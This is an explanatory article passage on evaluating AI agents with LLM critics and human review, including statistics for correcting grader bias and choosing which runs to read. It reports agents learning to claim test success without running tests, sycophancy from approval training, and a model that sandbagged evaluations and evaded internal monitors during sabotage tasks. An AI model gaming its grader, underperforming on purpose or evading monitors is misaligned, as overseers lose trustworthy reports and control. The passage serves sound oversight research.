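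More grading by the same judge does not replace human review. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a judge to find the best items in a set. When the judge's bias was left uncorrected, choosing more carefully which pairs to show it raised the share of the best items found only from 50% to 51%. Extra comparisons made the ranking more precise, but it was still wrong.

### Agents trained against their grader

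A critic is most misleading when the agent has learned to get high scores from it. Suppose the critic tends to pass sessions that end with a confident report of successful tests. If a developer rewards an agent for high scores, the agent can learn to write such reports whether or not it ran the tests. The critic's pass rate then rises, but much of the increase comes from a rise in *f*, the share of failures it passes. OpenAI's GPT-4o update followed the same pattern with users' ratings. Training on approval produced a sycophantic model that users in an A/B test approved of.

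Using a critic to select training data creates a milder version of this risk. An agent trained on sessions the critic scored highly is likely to score well with that critic later, even if its work is no better. Wang and colleagues trained a coding model on about 3,700 segments that their critic had scored highly. The number of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved rose from 233 to 239 out of 500, a gain small enough to be chance. Training on segments whose code had survived in full raised the total to 252. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on the critic's score alone could lead to reward hacking, and recommend that people check its verdicts.

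Simply choosing between versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent, all equally good, and the critic's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest pass rate will be almost two points above the mean, on average. If the developer then corrects the pass rates using *s* and *f* from the current agent, that gap grows to about ten points.

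*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that agents which improve themselves need fixed, rule-based checks as well as LLM judges. In the coding example, a rule could reject any claim of passing tests unless the record shows a test run after the last edit. The paper's evidence is limited because its agents and judges came from one model family and human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated to those experts labelled the rest. The argument for rules is still sound, because an agent can't satisfy a check on the test log just by writing a better summary. The developer should also keep a separate grader out of both training and selection, and have people grade fresh runs once the candidate is final.

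### Graders that depend on readable reasoning

Graders often need a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, as the monitor in the Astra replay did. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to conceal their intentions.

In its launch overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI says the results underline the need for ways to audit alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

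Human reviewers can miss this problem too. If the candidate never ran the tests, and neither its reasoning nor its summary mentions the omission, a reviewer who reads only those passages will pass the session, as the critic did. Their grades match, so prediction-powered inference has no error to correct. The reviewer has to look for the test run in the log, or run the tests on the finished code.

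The statistical methods treat the human grade as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers either agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only about 68% of human fixes that their projects had already merged, so reviewers can disagree substantially. Having two people grade some of the same runs would show how much of the gap between human and critic grades comes from disagreement between people.

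### Which runs should people read?

Which runs people should review depends on whether the developer wants to find failures or measure how common they are. A good monitor greatly reduces the reading needed to find rare failures. If 1% of 100,000 runs contain misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 1,890 runs, 900 of them correctly. Someone who read 1,890 runs at random would expect to find about 19 cases. The same monitor reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate the rate of misbehaviour by slightly less than half.

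The OpenHands critic is much less useful for finding failures. Out of every 1,000 segments, it marks 217 as failures, and 147 of those are real. Reviewers who read 217 segments at random would find about 100 failures. Reading only the segments the critic marked would find about 50% more, but would miss the other 313 failures.

Another option is to have people review the runs where two graders disagree or a score falls close to the pass mark. The results on ambiguous cases suggest that a small group of runs can contain most of a judge's errors, so this can be an efficient way to correct individual grades. But two graders may both give higher scores to confident summaries and pass the same bad session. Dorner and colleagues point out that letting a grader abstain when its confidence is low can also distort a comparison between agents if it abstains more often on one agent's work.

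People still need to review some runs chosen at random. Suppose the candidate has a new fault that affects 2% of its runs, and the critic gives all of those runs high scores. A reviewer who reads only low-scoring runs won't find it. A random sample of 150 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run, although the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. Random review also shows when the critic's error rates have changed. Reviewing only the runs that the critic failed can't do this, because that sample leaves out the bad runs that it passed.

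The developer can combine targeted and random review in one estimate by weighting the reviewed runs, as with oversampled sessions. Write π<sub>*i*</sub> for a run's chance of review, which must be known and above zero. The estimated success rate is then

(1/*N*) Σ *c<sub>i</sub>* + (1/*N*) Σ<sub>reviewed</sub> (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*) / π<sub>*i*</sub>

where the first sum covers all *N* runs. If people review half of the runs that the critic fails and 1% of those it passes, each reviewed fail counts twice and each reviewed pass counts 100 times.

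With the OpenHands critic, concentrating human review on low-scoring runs would barely improve the estimate of the success rate. The critic's passes and fails are similarly uncertain, since 40% of the segments it passed were failures and 32% of those it failed were successes. The most precise estimate from 1,000 reviews would use about 790 passes and 210 fails, almost the same as a random sample. A developer could have reviewers spend most of their time on a random sample and the rest looking for new faults in low-scoring and disputed runs. Reviewers should grade without seeing the critic's score, because a high score could lead them to overlook mistakes.
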